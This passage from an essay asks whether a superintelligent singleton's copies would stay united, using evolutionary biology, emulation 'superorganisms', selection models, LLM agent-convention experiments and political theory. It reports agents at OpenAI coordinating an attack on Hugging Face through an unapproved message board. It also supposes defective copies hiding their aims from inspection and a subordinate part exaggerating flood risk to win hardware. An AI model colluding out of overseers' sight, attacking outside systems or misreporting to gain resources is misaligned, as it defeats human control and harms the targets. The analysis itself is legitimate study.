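A human body consists of tens of trillions of cells, whose distant ancestors lived alone. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry treated the joining of cells into bodies as one of several transitions in which independent units combined into a larger one. Separate genes had earlier joined into chromosomes, and solitary insects later formed colonies. In *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, the test for such a transition is that units that could once reproduce on their own can no longer do so. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* adds that natural selection then acts on the larger unit instead of on each part separately.

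Copies of a superintelligence could fail this test. A liver cell soon dies outside the body, but a full copy of a program can run on any computer that is large enough. The copies could function apart, so if they stayed together, it would be because they had the same goals. A specialised part that could only forecast floods would be more like the liver cell.

Biologists have a precise idea of when parts share interests. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts two parties as in conflict only when natural selection would favour a different outcome for each. A body must divide its energy between keeping itself alive and producing offspring, and different cells do these two jobs. But all the cells carry the same genes, so the same division is best for all of them. Bourke calls this a trade-off rather than a conflict.

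Insect colonies are families, not clones, so their members' interests can differ. Biologists disagree about how much this mattered when colonies first evolved. Jacobus Boomsma argues that it hardly mattered, because founding pairs mated for life, which made helpers as closely related to the siblings they raised as to any offspring of their own. Bourke replies that colony members could still conflict over, for example, which female would replace a dead queen. They agree that the first multicellular bodies had no internal conflict because their cells were clones. Copies of a superintelligence would also start out identical, so any conflict among them would have to develop later.

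### Policing among bees and cells

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares half her genes with her own son and a quarter with a son of the queen. How closely she is related to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If *n* males father equal shares of the workers, the average relatedness is

1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

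| Males the queen mated with | Worker's relatedness to the queen's sons | Worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. A worker's genes therefore do best if she lays eggs herself and stops the others from laying. Workers eat one another's eggs, and *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* calls this the best example of mutual policing in nature. It resembles how Boehm's foragers policed their leaders, although bees need no shared idea of a rule.

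Relatedness may not be the main reason that social insect workers police one another. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that they do so to keep the colony efficient, and not purely because they are closer kin to the queen's sons. Policing also does not end the conflict. *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites* describes workers that have an unusual capacity to lay eggs and tend to move into other colonies and reproduce there.

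Cells in a body start as clones, but mutations make some different. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when they become dangerous, do specialised work, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells break some or all of these rules. Bodies have several overlapping checks on cell division, and a cell that starts dividing at the wrong time often sets off its own death. These defences are good but imperfect. In more than 9,000 post-mortem examinations, 2.8 per cent of mammals had cancer, and cancers or similar growths also occur in plants, fungi and algae.

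Aktipis and colleagues use "cheating" to mean only that a cell gains by breaking a shared rule. Cells do not plan, so a tumour is a poor example of politics. A defective copy of a superintelligence could be more like a political opponent, because it might know its own aims, hide them from inspection and look for allies.

### Copies that accept deletion

The best-known argument that copies would stay united concerns emulations, or uploaded human minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

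Its members' willingness to be deleted would make a superorganism very productive. They could save a worker's state when she was most rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. They could also test thousands of ways to train a worker, keep the best result and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would refuse both practices. In a competitive market, new copies would keep appearing until wages barely paid for the computers they ran on, and then even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid everyone else for hardware.

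Deletion would also keep the members loyal. Copies' values can change as they have different experiences, but a superorganism could delete each copy and replace it with a fresh one before its values had changed much. Shulman imagines an army, a bureaucracy and a police force made up of billions of copies of one tested individual, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident outside the force. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or an appalling permanent tyranny equally well.

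People might not agree to die even if a copy of them would live on. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. A little over a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer leaned the other way. He points out that the survey did not ask about someone who dies while a sibling copy lives on. But a few willing people would be enough for his argument, because they could be copied without limit. The argument is stronger for a superintelligence that people design from scratch, which need not have an evolved fear of death.

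Superorganisms could still have politics with one another. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, each team containing one copy from each superorganism. The inspectors would run inside a sealed program that all parties could check, and could send out only short, public messages. If this worked on a large enough scale, it would create a composite singleton. Its politics would take place among perhaps five or six internally united lineages, and would look more like diplomacy than an election.

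### What strong selection leaves

Shulman's argument depends on strong competition, and a simple model of selection can show how strong it has to be. Let a policy, π, be a complete rule for how a mind acts in every situation, and let *S*(π) be how well that policy does in competition. If β measures the strength of selection, the share of minds that end up with policy π is

*p*(π) = *e*^(β*S*(π)) / *Z*,

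where *Z* is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose three policies score 3, 2 and 1.

| Strength of selection (β) | Policy scoring 3 | Policy scoring 2 | Policy scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

As selection gets stronger, nearly every mind ends up with the best policy, but some variety can survive. If two policies tie for best, each keeps half the minds. Minds can also still differ in ways that don't affect success, such as their taste in music, and in ways that affect it only slightly if selection leaves a little slack.

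Variety is much more robust when a policy's score depends on what others are doing. If nearly every trader relies on the same forecast, a trader with a different one can make money from their shared mistakes, until too many people copy her. In such cases, stronger selection tends to preserve the mixture, because a policy scores worse once it becomes too common. This is partly why billions of years of evolution have not produced a single organism that does everything best.

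The mixture would collapse if greater intelligence always won, whatever the others did, but this is a very strong assumption. A sufficiently intelligent mind could perhaps copy every other mind's strategy and add some of its own, much as humans can't outswim a dolphin but can build submarines. But intelligence uses energy and hardware, so at some point more of it may not be worth the extra resources. Some strategies also work only for whoever already holds a position. For example, a stranger who could do the mayor's job better still couldn't sign a building permit.

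If the assumption held, the winner could still create its own specialist for every kind of work, as a body has neurons and liver cells. It would then be a supermind, a mind with a huge number of subordinate minds that hold no resources of their own, set none of their own goals and have no control over how they are updated. These subordinate minds might vary more than the participants in any human economy. Yet the supermind could rewrite any of them at will, and it would try to eliminate any part that began to pursue aims of its own.

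The model is more informative about a singleton's past than its future. Once supreme, a singleton has no competitors to select against it, so β for the singleton as a whole falls to zero. It could keep wasteful or quarrelsome parts for as long as it liked. It would decide whether any further selection took place and what counted as success.

### What one mind may be unable to reproduce

Independence helps minds try ideas that a central planner would have rejected and notice one another's mistakes. A supermind could try to get the same benefits by running many different minds inside itself. The internalization gap is whatever benefit it could not reproduce this way.

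Suppose a world of independent minds would make 100 useful discoveries a year before losses to quarrels and duplicated work. A supermind with the same hardware avoids those losses but makes only 90. If the losses are equivalent to 30 discoveries, the supermind still makes more. If they are equivalent to only 5, the independent minds make more, and a supermind that cares about discoveries has a reason to leave some minds independent. It might let groups of them work apart for decades and then collect what they had learned. These groups would be something like provinces, though the supermind could abolish them at any time.

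Nobody has measured the gap for minds anywhere near superintelligence. There is a little evidence from current AI systems, which often answer questions better when several of them debate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of one debate system found it critical to use different underlying models. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites work that links dense communication among agents to premature agreement on scientific ideas. Many copies of one mind in constant contact may therefore be worth less than the same number of varied minds that talk less often.

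But a supermind could build varied parts and limit how often they talked. The evidence favours differences in knowledge and method, which the parts could have while sharing the same goals. The evidence would support giving the parts goals of their own only if some discoveries came from people whose goals differed from the supermind's, and who would have stopped looking if they had shared its goals. Human science may include such discoveries, but it is hard to say how many.

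### How the parts could come apart

Identical copies stop being identical once they learn from different experiences. Suppose one copy of the singleton spends ten years with the farmers on the river and another spends ten years with the fishers. Each may come to believe that its own group needs the water more. If the copies still have the same goals, they disagree only because they have different information, and they can settle the matter by sharing what they know. The disagreement becomes political if the farmers' copy has begun to care about farmers for their own sake.

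Shulman's remedy of resetting copies to a saved state would prevent this, at the price of whatever they had learned since. A singleton could keep the useful part by having each copy write a report before its deletion, but a copy that had come to favour the farmers would write a report that favoured them too. (Whether one mind could keep its own goals fixed over a very long time is a separate problem.)

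If each of a billion copies has a one-in-a-million chance per year of developing seriously different goals, about a thousand will do so every year. Similarly, an animal with more cells has more chances to develop cancer. Yet, as Aktipis and colleagues note, whales and elephants get less cancer than their number of cells would suggest, probably because large animals have evolved better defences. That is mildly reassuring about the risks of size, but those defences took a long time and many deaths to evolve, and a singleton would have to design its own before it could learn much from failure.

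Parts might also compete for computing resources. A part that forecasts floods and a part that maintains bridges could together use more hardware than there is. If both shared the singleton's goals, they would settle this honestly. But the singleton might find it easier to build a forecaster that cares only about forecasts, since such a narrow goal is simple to train and check. That forecaster would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of floods to get more hardware. The singleton would then face the agency problem that faithful copies were supposed to remove, and its parts might come to behave like the departments of a large ministry.

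Distance makes all of this harder to control. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. The Spanish crown ruled its American colonies by letters that took months to arrive, and its officials used the formula "I obey but do not execute" for orders they thought unsuitable. The empire still lasted three centuries, so delay alone doesn't break up a state.

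Delay would matter more to a faster mind. If a superintelligence thought a million times faster than a person, it could do about 19 years of human thinking while waiting ten minutes for a signal. A cable signal to the far side of the Earth takes about a tenth of a second, which would seem like more than a day. The superintelligence's parts would have to make most decisions without asking the centre. Copies with the same goals could manage this quite well, because each could predict what the others would do. Delay is dangerous mainly because it gives differences between the parts time to grow before anyone can correct them.

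### What a split would mean for residents

Residents would regain some influence if the parts of a singleton formed rival factions. In the earlier example, a ruler with a strength of 20 could ignore three people with strengths of 5, 4 and 3. If the ruler splits into two halves of 10, any one of the three can decide which half wins, even the weakest. In general, with factions of strength *R*₁ and *R*₂, where *R*₁ is the larger, the residents together can tip the balance if

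*R*₁ − *R*₂ < *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ*.

A split of 15 to 5 meets this condition, since the difference is 10 and the three have 12 between them, but a split of 17 to 3 does not, since the difference is 14.

Residents would probably be far weaker than this compared with a superintelligence, so they could tip only a very even split between its factions. They might also suffer badly if those factions fought. If neither faction could suppress the other, the singleton would have given way to a multipolar world, one with several independent powers. A singleton can therefore survive only internal politics mild enough for the whole to overrule any part, which limits what residents could gain from them.

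### Debate without separate interests

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a paper from a Google research team, calls the idea of a single superintelligent mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for many minds to work together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand the economy his accounts helped to run. The paper expects AI to grow in the same way, as a society of people and AI agents. The agents would split into copies, argue and recombine, and the society would have institutions in which "power must check power".

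Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, language models that write long chains of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and several ordinary ones, and had another language model examine the results. The reasoning models wrote questions and answered them, changed perspective and reconciled opposing views much more often, even when the ordinary models' chains of thought were at least as long.

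The team then tested whether this helped. In a smaller model, they amplified an internal feature that is active in conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and it fell to 23.8 per cent when they suppressed the feature. Amplifying randomly chosen features helped much less. They also trained models with rewards only for correct answers in the right format, and conversational behaviour still increased.

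The steering result is good evidence that something about conversational reasoning helps a small model with one kind of puzzle. It is weaker evidence that several minds are at work, because a single novelist can write an argument between five characters. Two of the three people who wrote the Google paper also worked on these experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The experiments are also more compatible with a single superintelligence than Evans and colleagues suggest. If one model can simulate a useful debate, one mind can reproduce at least part of what a society does, and the internalization gap is smaller. Even if intelligence always needs many perspectives, a single agent might be able to hold them all.

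The simulated voices disagree and the model needs a single answer, so in a thin sense they meet both of Waldron's circumstances of politics. But their debate is closer to what Bourke calls a trade-off than to a conflict. The voices arose in training that rewarded the whole model for being right, and none of them gains or loses by the outcome, whereas a farmer who argues for a dam still has a dry field if the town decides against it.

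Jurors have no personal stake in a verdict, but their arguments can still be political because they bring convictions with them and still hold them after the vote. A juror who thinks the law is too harsh on the poor may go on to campaign against it. So the parts of a singleton could have politics without being selfish, as long as their aims differed and lasted beyond a single decision. A singleton whose parts lacked such aims could hold a million debates a second among them and still be doing what a careful person does when she argues with herself.

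A mind of this kind would still need organisation. In the theory of teams developed by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, members share a goal but have different information, and the team still has to decide who reports to whom and who acts on what. Some of the singleton's parts might therefore look like departments and committees from outside, even if none of them pursued a rival aim.

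### What groups of AI agents do now

Experiments with current language models show that a group of copies can behave in ways that no single copy does. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group using the same model. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten letters and gained points if the letters matched. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

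Groups also developed preferences that their members had not shown at first. When agents chose evenly between two letters on their first turn, their groups still eventually agreed on one letter much more often than the other. Testing one copy of a singleton therefore might not reveal how a billion copies would behave together.

The researchers could overturn a letter the agents had agreed on by adding agents that always picked a different one. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 25 per cent in an experiment with people. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that the share needed also depends on the size of the group and on which convention is already in place.

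Position in a network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours. In a network of 10,000 where a few agents had many connections, the typical share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if placed at random and 35 per cent if they held the least connected positions. A small faction inside a large mind might therefore have a disproportionate effect if it held well-connected positions.

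These results come from settings very unlike a superintelligence. The agents chose between letters or words and had nothing at stake except matching, so they had to coordinate but had no conflict. The researchers added the committed minorities themselves. Passaro and colleagues used recorded response patterns from four older models instead of running live models. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable, since the agents behave inconsistently. A superintelligence that found its copies drifting into a bad convention could simply announce a better one.

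An incident in July 2026 involved more capable agents and had real consequences. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how agents at OpenAI used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents worked together on the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

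The incident is evidence that separate agents can form large teams that their makers did not intend, which makes it harder to assume that a singleton's parts would cooperate only as instructed. But one could also cite it as evidence that a singleton would stay united, since hundreds of agents that started apart joined a common effort instead of splitting into rival ones. About 500 did not join the attack, and we can't tell from that number alone whether they objected, were busy with something else or never had the chance. Unlike the parts of a singleton, the agents did not belong to a single mind that could inspect and rewrite them. One incident among much weaker systems can hardly settle whether a superintelligence would stay united.

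## A world without rival states

A singleton whose parts stayed united would still differ from every government so far, because it would have no outside rivals. States put much of their effort into dealing with enemies, allies and competitors, and some of their domestic institutions may have begun as ways to pay for wars. Fighting between groups is much older than states, and chimpanzees do it too.

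### Chimpanzee raids

Male chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory and sometimes kill members of other groups. Between 1998 and 2008 the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them in one area to the north-east. In 2009 they moved into that area, expanding their territory by 22 per cent. The primatologist John Mitani and two colleagues reported in 2010 that the killings had led to this expansion.

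The extra land seems to have been valuable. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) counted 15 births in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. The share of trees in fruit did not rise, so better fruit crops are an unlikely explanation. Wood and colleagues think females ate better on the larger territory and fewer neighbours were left to kill infants. But they studied only one expansion by one group, and something else may have changed in the same years.

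The chimpanzees may not have been fighting for land the way an army does. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Land grab*, David Watts, who worked on both studies, doubts that "warfare" is the right word, because researchers don't know how well the animals understand their own actions.

The Ngogo group later broke in two. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), its Western and Central clusters began to avoid each other in 2015, a year after the deaths of several adult males who may have linked them. By 2018 they were separate groups of 83 and 107 animals. The smaller Western group then started killing its former companions. Up to 2024, researchers recorded seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports that the only other documented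 split happened at Gombe in Tanzania in the early 1970s. Researchers had fed the chimpanzees there, which may have affected their behaviour, but nobody fed the animals at Ngogo.

Aaron Sandel, who led the study of the split, warns against calling it a civil war. But he argues that if broken relationships are enough to make chimpanzees kill former companions, ethnicity and religion may matter less in human conflicts than people assume. Two splits among apes are weak evidence for a claim about human wars, but better evidence that hostile groups can form without flags or borders. Residents of a singleton could probably still form such groups, and although the singleton could stop them from killing one another, it might not be able to end their hostility.

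Bonobo groups are much more tolerant of each other than chimpanzee groups are. They often spend long periods together, and *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes intense aggression between them as rarer than among chimpanzees. Humans are equally closely related to both species, so we can't infer from either how hostile human groups would be without states.

### How war may have built states

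Human groups can tax people to pay for their fighting, and the sociologist Charles Tilly thought European states grew this way. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he compares governments to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. Governments do much the same when they provoke or invent foreign threats and tax their citizens to meet them. In one of his examples, a prince spends 50 million pounds keeping out enemies and controlling his subjects, but collects 75 million from them and keeps the difference.

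Tilly argues that rulers built states largely by accident. A king who wanted a larger army needed more money, so he hired tax collectors and accountants and set up courts. These also helped him control the local lords. When ordinary people resisted strongly enough, he had to offer them concessions such as guarantees of rights or a representative assembly. Taxes raised during a war seldom came all the way down afterwards. In Britain, taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

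Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". The most damaging criticism of it is that England had central courts and taxation in the twelfth century, long before the expensive wars of 1500 to 1800 that supposedly made them necessary (Grzymala-Busse 2024, *Tilly Goes to Church*). Rulers copied many of these institutions from the Catholic Church, which already knew how to collect taxes, answer petitions and keep accounts. War also merged small states less steadily than Tilly's account suggests, since Germany and Italy stayed divided until the nineteenth century. Grzymala-Busse blames this division on the medieval popes, who used alliances and proxy wars to weaken any ruler they saw as a threat, above all the German emperors.

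War seems to have helped the largest states expand after about 1500, so a weaker version of Tilly's argument may be right. Europeans would probably have had courts and parliaments without constant war, but rulers would have needed less money and might have conceded less to get it.

Tilly says states use organised force to do four things: fight rivals abroad, suppress rivals at home, protect their supporters from enemies, and collect the money and men to do all this. A singleton would have no rivals abroad, so it wouldn't need a foreign ministry, spies, allies or conscripts to deal with them. It could still suppress challengers and protect residents from one another. But it couldn't blame high taxes on a foreign enemy unless it invented one. Residents also couldn't compare their taxes with those of other states to judge whether they were paying too much for protection.

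### An arms race in numbers

States often arm even when all would be better off unarmed. Suppose the river from earlier sections runs between two independent states, East and West. Each has 10 units of income, and arming costs 3. If only one arms, it can force the other to hand over 5. The table gives East's result first.

| | West stays unarmed | West arms |
|---|---|---|
| **East stays unarmed** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
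| **East arms** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If West stays unarmed, East gets 12 by arming and 10 by not arming. If West arms, East gets 7 by arming and 5 by not arming. East therefore does better to arm whatever West does, and West is in the same position. So both arm and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each if neither had armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a singleton fines any state that arms 4 units.

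| | West stays unarmed | West arms |
|---|---|---|
| **East stays unarmed** | 10, 10 | 5, 8 |
| **East arms** | 8, 5 | 3, 3 |

East now does better to stay unarmed in both columns, and so does West. They get 10 each, and the singleton never collects a fine. In general, if arming costs *c*, the armed state can take *g* from an unarmed one, and the singleton detects arming with probability *q*, then a fine *F* deters both states when

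*qF* > *g* − *c*.

Here *g* − *c* is 2, so any fine above 2 deters violations if the singleton catches every one. If it catches only half, the fine has to be more than 4. The singleton also has to be strong enough to collect the fine from a state that has just armed itself.

East and West might get the same result by treaty. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, discusses a proposal for countries to deposit money in advance and lose it if they break an agreement, which would work like the fine. But sovereign states have no reliable way to bind themselves. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they avoid the war by giving that state 60 per cent of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, and it can demand more the next year.

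Checking that states keep their promises is also hard. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but hid a way to cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling fakes while it kept its weapons.

Groups sometimes solve such problems without a ruler. Assadi describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the arrangement themselves. Governments also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But it is much harder for a state to see what is in another's laboratories than for a fisher to see who is in his spot. A singleton would help most where cheating is hard to detect and brings large gains.

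### What else a singleton could prevent

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve four problems, including arms races and a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who compete to reach new resources first. Those who stop to use what they have found fall behind those who spend everything on going further, so the race could use up most of the resources they are competing for. A singleton could limit how fast anyone expands.

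Bostrom also hopes a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. One state or group might develop superintelligence first, then use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. This is an odd argument for a singleton, because that group might become one itself. Bostrom answers that people who formed a singleton beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. His argument therefore supports creating a particular kind of singleton early, rather than singletons in general.

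The last item on Bostrom's list is harmful evolution, in which competition favours traits that nobody would have chosen. Assadi makes the fullest case for worrying about it, and his main example is farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers. Farming spread over most of the world even though most people would probably have rejected it if they could have chosen together.

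Modern countries seem to have more choice. Many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and Assadi thinks using more of it would make them more competitive. He suspects this freedom is temporary. People now have wealth to spare, and technology changes too quickly for competition to select the most successful institutions. If growth and invention stop, competition could again determine how people live. Digital minds might face even stronger pressure, since they could copy and modify themselves. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

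Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, very strong cooperation between states, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its rivals. Before ships could reach them, some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had this kind of protection. If the future is bound to be an unchosen one when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no defensive advantage),

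where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier protections are missing. Someone who put these at 50, 60 and 50 per cent would get 15 per cent. (The numbers are invented, since Assadi gives none of his own.) His aim is only to show that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

A singleton would make it possible to choose the future, but very few people might get to choose. Assadi counts humanity as having chosen if "some group of humans" once decided what goals to give the machines that run the world. Everyone else would have had no more say than hunter-gatherers had about farming.

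### When people can leave

Rival states also limit how badly any one of them can rule. Bostrom observes that people can emigrate from a badly run state, that better-run neighbours can overtake or invade it, and that ideas from those neighbours can inspire reform. None of this would help against a bad singleton. He compares creating a singleton to putting all our eggs in one basket.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice") work together. Suppose a ruler's neighbour taxes people 20, and moving there costs 15. The ruler can then tax his own people up to about 35 before they would be better off leaving. If he raises taxes further, he will lose taxpayers, so he has a reason to listen when they complain. If there were no neighbouring state to move to, this limit on taxes would disappear.

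Exit can also weaken voice, because the most effective critics may be the first to leave. Roughly three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Afterward, the government sometimes got rid of dissidents by letting them go west. But in 1989, thousands escaped through Hungary while crowds at home demanded change, and Hirschman concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other. Under a singleton, residents would have no outside country to escape to, so they could not back their complaints with a threat to leave.

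They would also find it harder to know what to complain about. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, and that its leaders would have no direct evidence that a better way of life existed. East Germans could watch West German television. (How long a bad singleton could last is a question about succession and reform.)

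### Europe after Rome

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe became rich partly because no empire replaced the Roman one. Its many states had to compete, and people with unwelcome ideas could look for a more sympathetic ruler. Columbus, for example, got money for his voyage from Spain after Portugal had turned him down. In China, the Ming court stopped its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and there was no rival Chinese court to continue them.

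Historians disputed arguments of this kind well before Scheidel's book. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as those of Europe until the late eighteenth century. He thought England then pulled ahead largely because it had coal within easy reach and access to land in the Americas. Scheidel can reply that competition was one reason Europeans went to the Americas.

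Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong defend large empires more directly in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011). They credit China's unity with long periods of peace, low taxes and a huge internal market. European wars did great damage, but they also drove manufacturers into walled cities, where expensive labour made machines worth buying. If they are right, Europe's division helped industry mainly by accident, and a peaceful ruler might have achieved the same effect in less destructive ways.

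India is another difficulty, because competing states ruled it for long periods without an industrial revolution. Scheidel treats division as necessary for Europe's breakthrough but not enough to cause it. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr suggests that Europe also had a community of scholars who wrote to one another across borders. If one government banned a book, a printer in another country could still publish it.

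Historians have only a handful of large regions to compare, so they may never settle how much political division mattered. The argument for division is strongest where a ruler might block good ideas out of fear or ignorance. A superintelligence would presumably be less ignorant than the Ming court and would have no rival to fear. It could also do much of the inventing itself. Rivalry would still help if independent minds found things that the superintelligence could not.

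### Kant's fear and Wendt's hope

Immanuel Kant feared a world state even though he wanted permanent peace. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary league of free republics, whose members could keep the peace without giving up their independence.

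In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that states will eventually move beyond a league and form a world state. He argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that those who lack this recognition will keep struggling for it. War is also becoming more destructive, which gives everyone a growing reason to accept common rules. He expects states to pass through stages of closer cooperation and collective defence first. The world state would have a monopoly on organised violence, and its people would have to regard it as legitimate, but it wouldn't need a single army or one central government. Wendt also allows that conquest could produce a world state, provided the conqueror came to recognise the defeated as full subjects.

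Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable is too strong, because a nuclear war could end the process and people who lack recognition sometimes give up. But his answer to Kant is reasonable for a composite singleton, since a world state that left most decisions to its members would be much less like a universal monarchy.

A superintelligence fits neither account well. It could enforce its laws as firmly in a distant village as in the capital, so Kant's reason for expecting collapse mostly fails. But collapse was also what would have ended the despotism he feared, so a superintelligence's despotism might last. Wendt's argument assumes that a ruler can't be secure until it recognises its subjects as equals, which is true only if they can cause trouble when it doesn't. A singleton could be secure without recognising anyone. Residents might still come to see it as legitimate if it treated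 them well, but Wendt's argument gives no reason why it would have to.

### Competition by permission

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies inside itself, to reduce the danger of making the same mistake everywhere. China offers a partial example. In 1980 its government opened special economic zones, including one at Shenzhen, to let foreign firms invest under looser rules. When the zones did well, officials extended similar policies elsewhere. The central government learned a great deal from the zones, even though it could have closed them at any time. But it could not use them to test whether the country would do better under another party.

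A singleton's provinces could compete in much the same way. If residents could move freely, a governor who taxed them too heavily would lose them to the province next door. In the earlier example, this would stop him from charging more than 35 while the next province charged 20. But this competition could not restrain the singleton itself, because it could order both provinces to charge 60, and then nobody would gain by moving.

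Assadi distinguishes competition that someone sets up for a purpose, as when firms compete under a country's laws, from competition that nobody planned. Planned competition is safer because whoever set it up can stop it when it does harm, but they also decide what counts as winning. A singleton that judged its provinces by how few accidents they had might close one where people were happy but many climbed mountains, whereas an independent state could have accepted the risk.

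A singleton would also have to decide what to do with failing societies. If it let their residents leave and the societies disappear, it might end up with only one kind of society. If it subsidized them, they would have less reason to improve. It could restrict movement to keep societies distinct, but then some residents would be stuck in a bad one so that others could learn from it.

Grzymala-Busse shows that the medieval popes deliberately kept Europe divided to protect themselves, since a united empire could have threatened them. A singleton would lack this lasting reason to keep its provinces apart, because they could not threaten it even if they united. They would stay different only while the singleton cared about what it could learn from them, or about difference for its own sake.

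Keeping varied societies could therefore help a well-meaning singleton discover its mistakes. If it wrongly believed that children did best without competitive games, evidence from a province that still had them could reveal the error. Variety would give much less protection against a singleton with bad goals, which could abolish any province that made it look bad.

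## Succession, reform and permanence

People who cannot vote out, overthrow or escape a bad ruler can still outlive him. Death has ended many reigns that no rival could. A superintelligence need not age, so people living under a bad singleton would need some other way to change who ruled them or how they were ruled.

### How animals lose and inherit rank

An alpha chimpanzee usually keeps his position for a few years. At Gombe in Tanzania, a male named Mike was alpha for about six years in the 1960s, and his successor, Humphrey, for about two. Ntologi's first reign at Mahale was unusually long, at nearly twelve years. Illness can end a reign as easily as a stronger rival can. Freud, a later alpha at Gombe, fell ill in 1997 and lost his position to his younger brother Frodo, who lost it when he became ill about five years later. An alpha's sons have no claim to succeed him, so each new alpha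 has to win the position with his own strength and allies.

Among spotted hyenas, a daughter usually takes the rank just below her mother's. Her mother backs her in fights while she is a cub, and other hyenas learn to give way to her. Ilany, Holekamp and Akçay (2021), in *Rank-dependent social inheritance determines social network structure in spotted hyenas*, found that young hyenas inherit their mothers' companions as well. They used records of 73,767 interactions over 27 years. A young hyena's relationships resembled its mother's for up to six years, and the resemblance was closer when the mother ranked high. Young hyenas with stronger ties to their mothers also lived longer, but this may be because healthy cubs form stronger ties.

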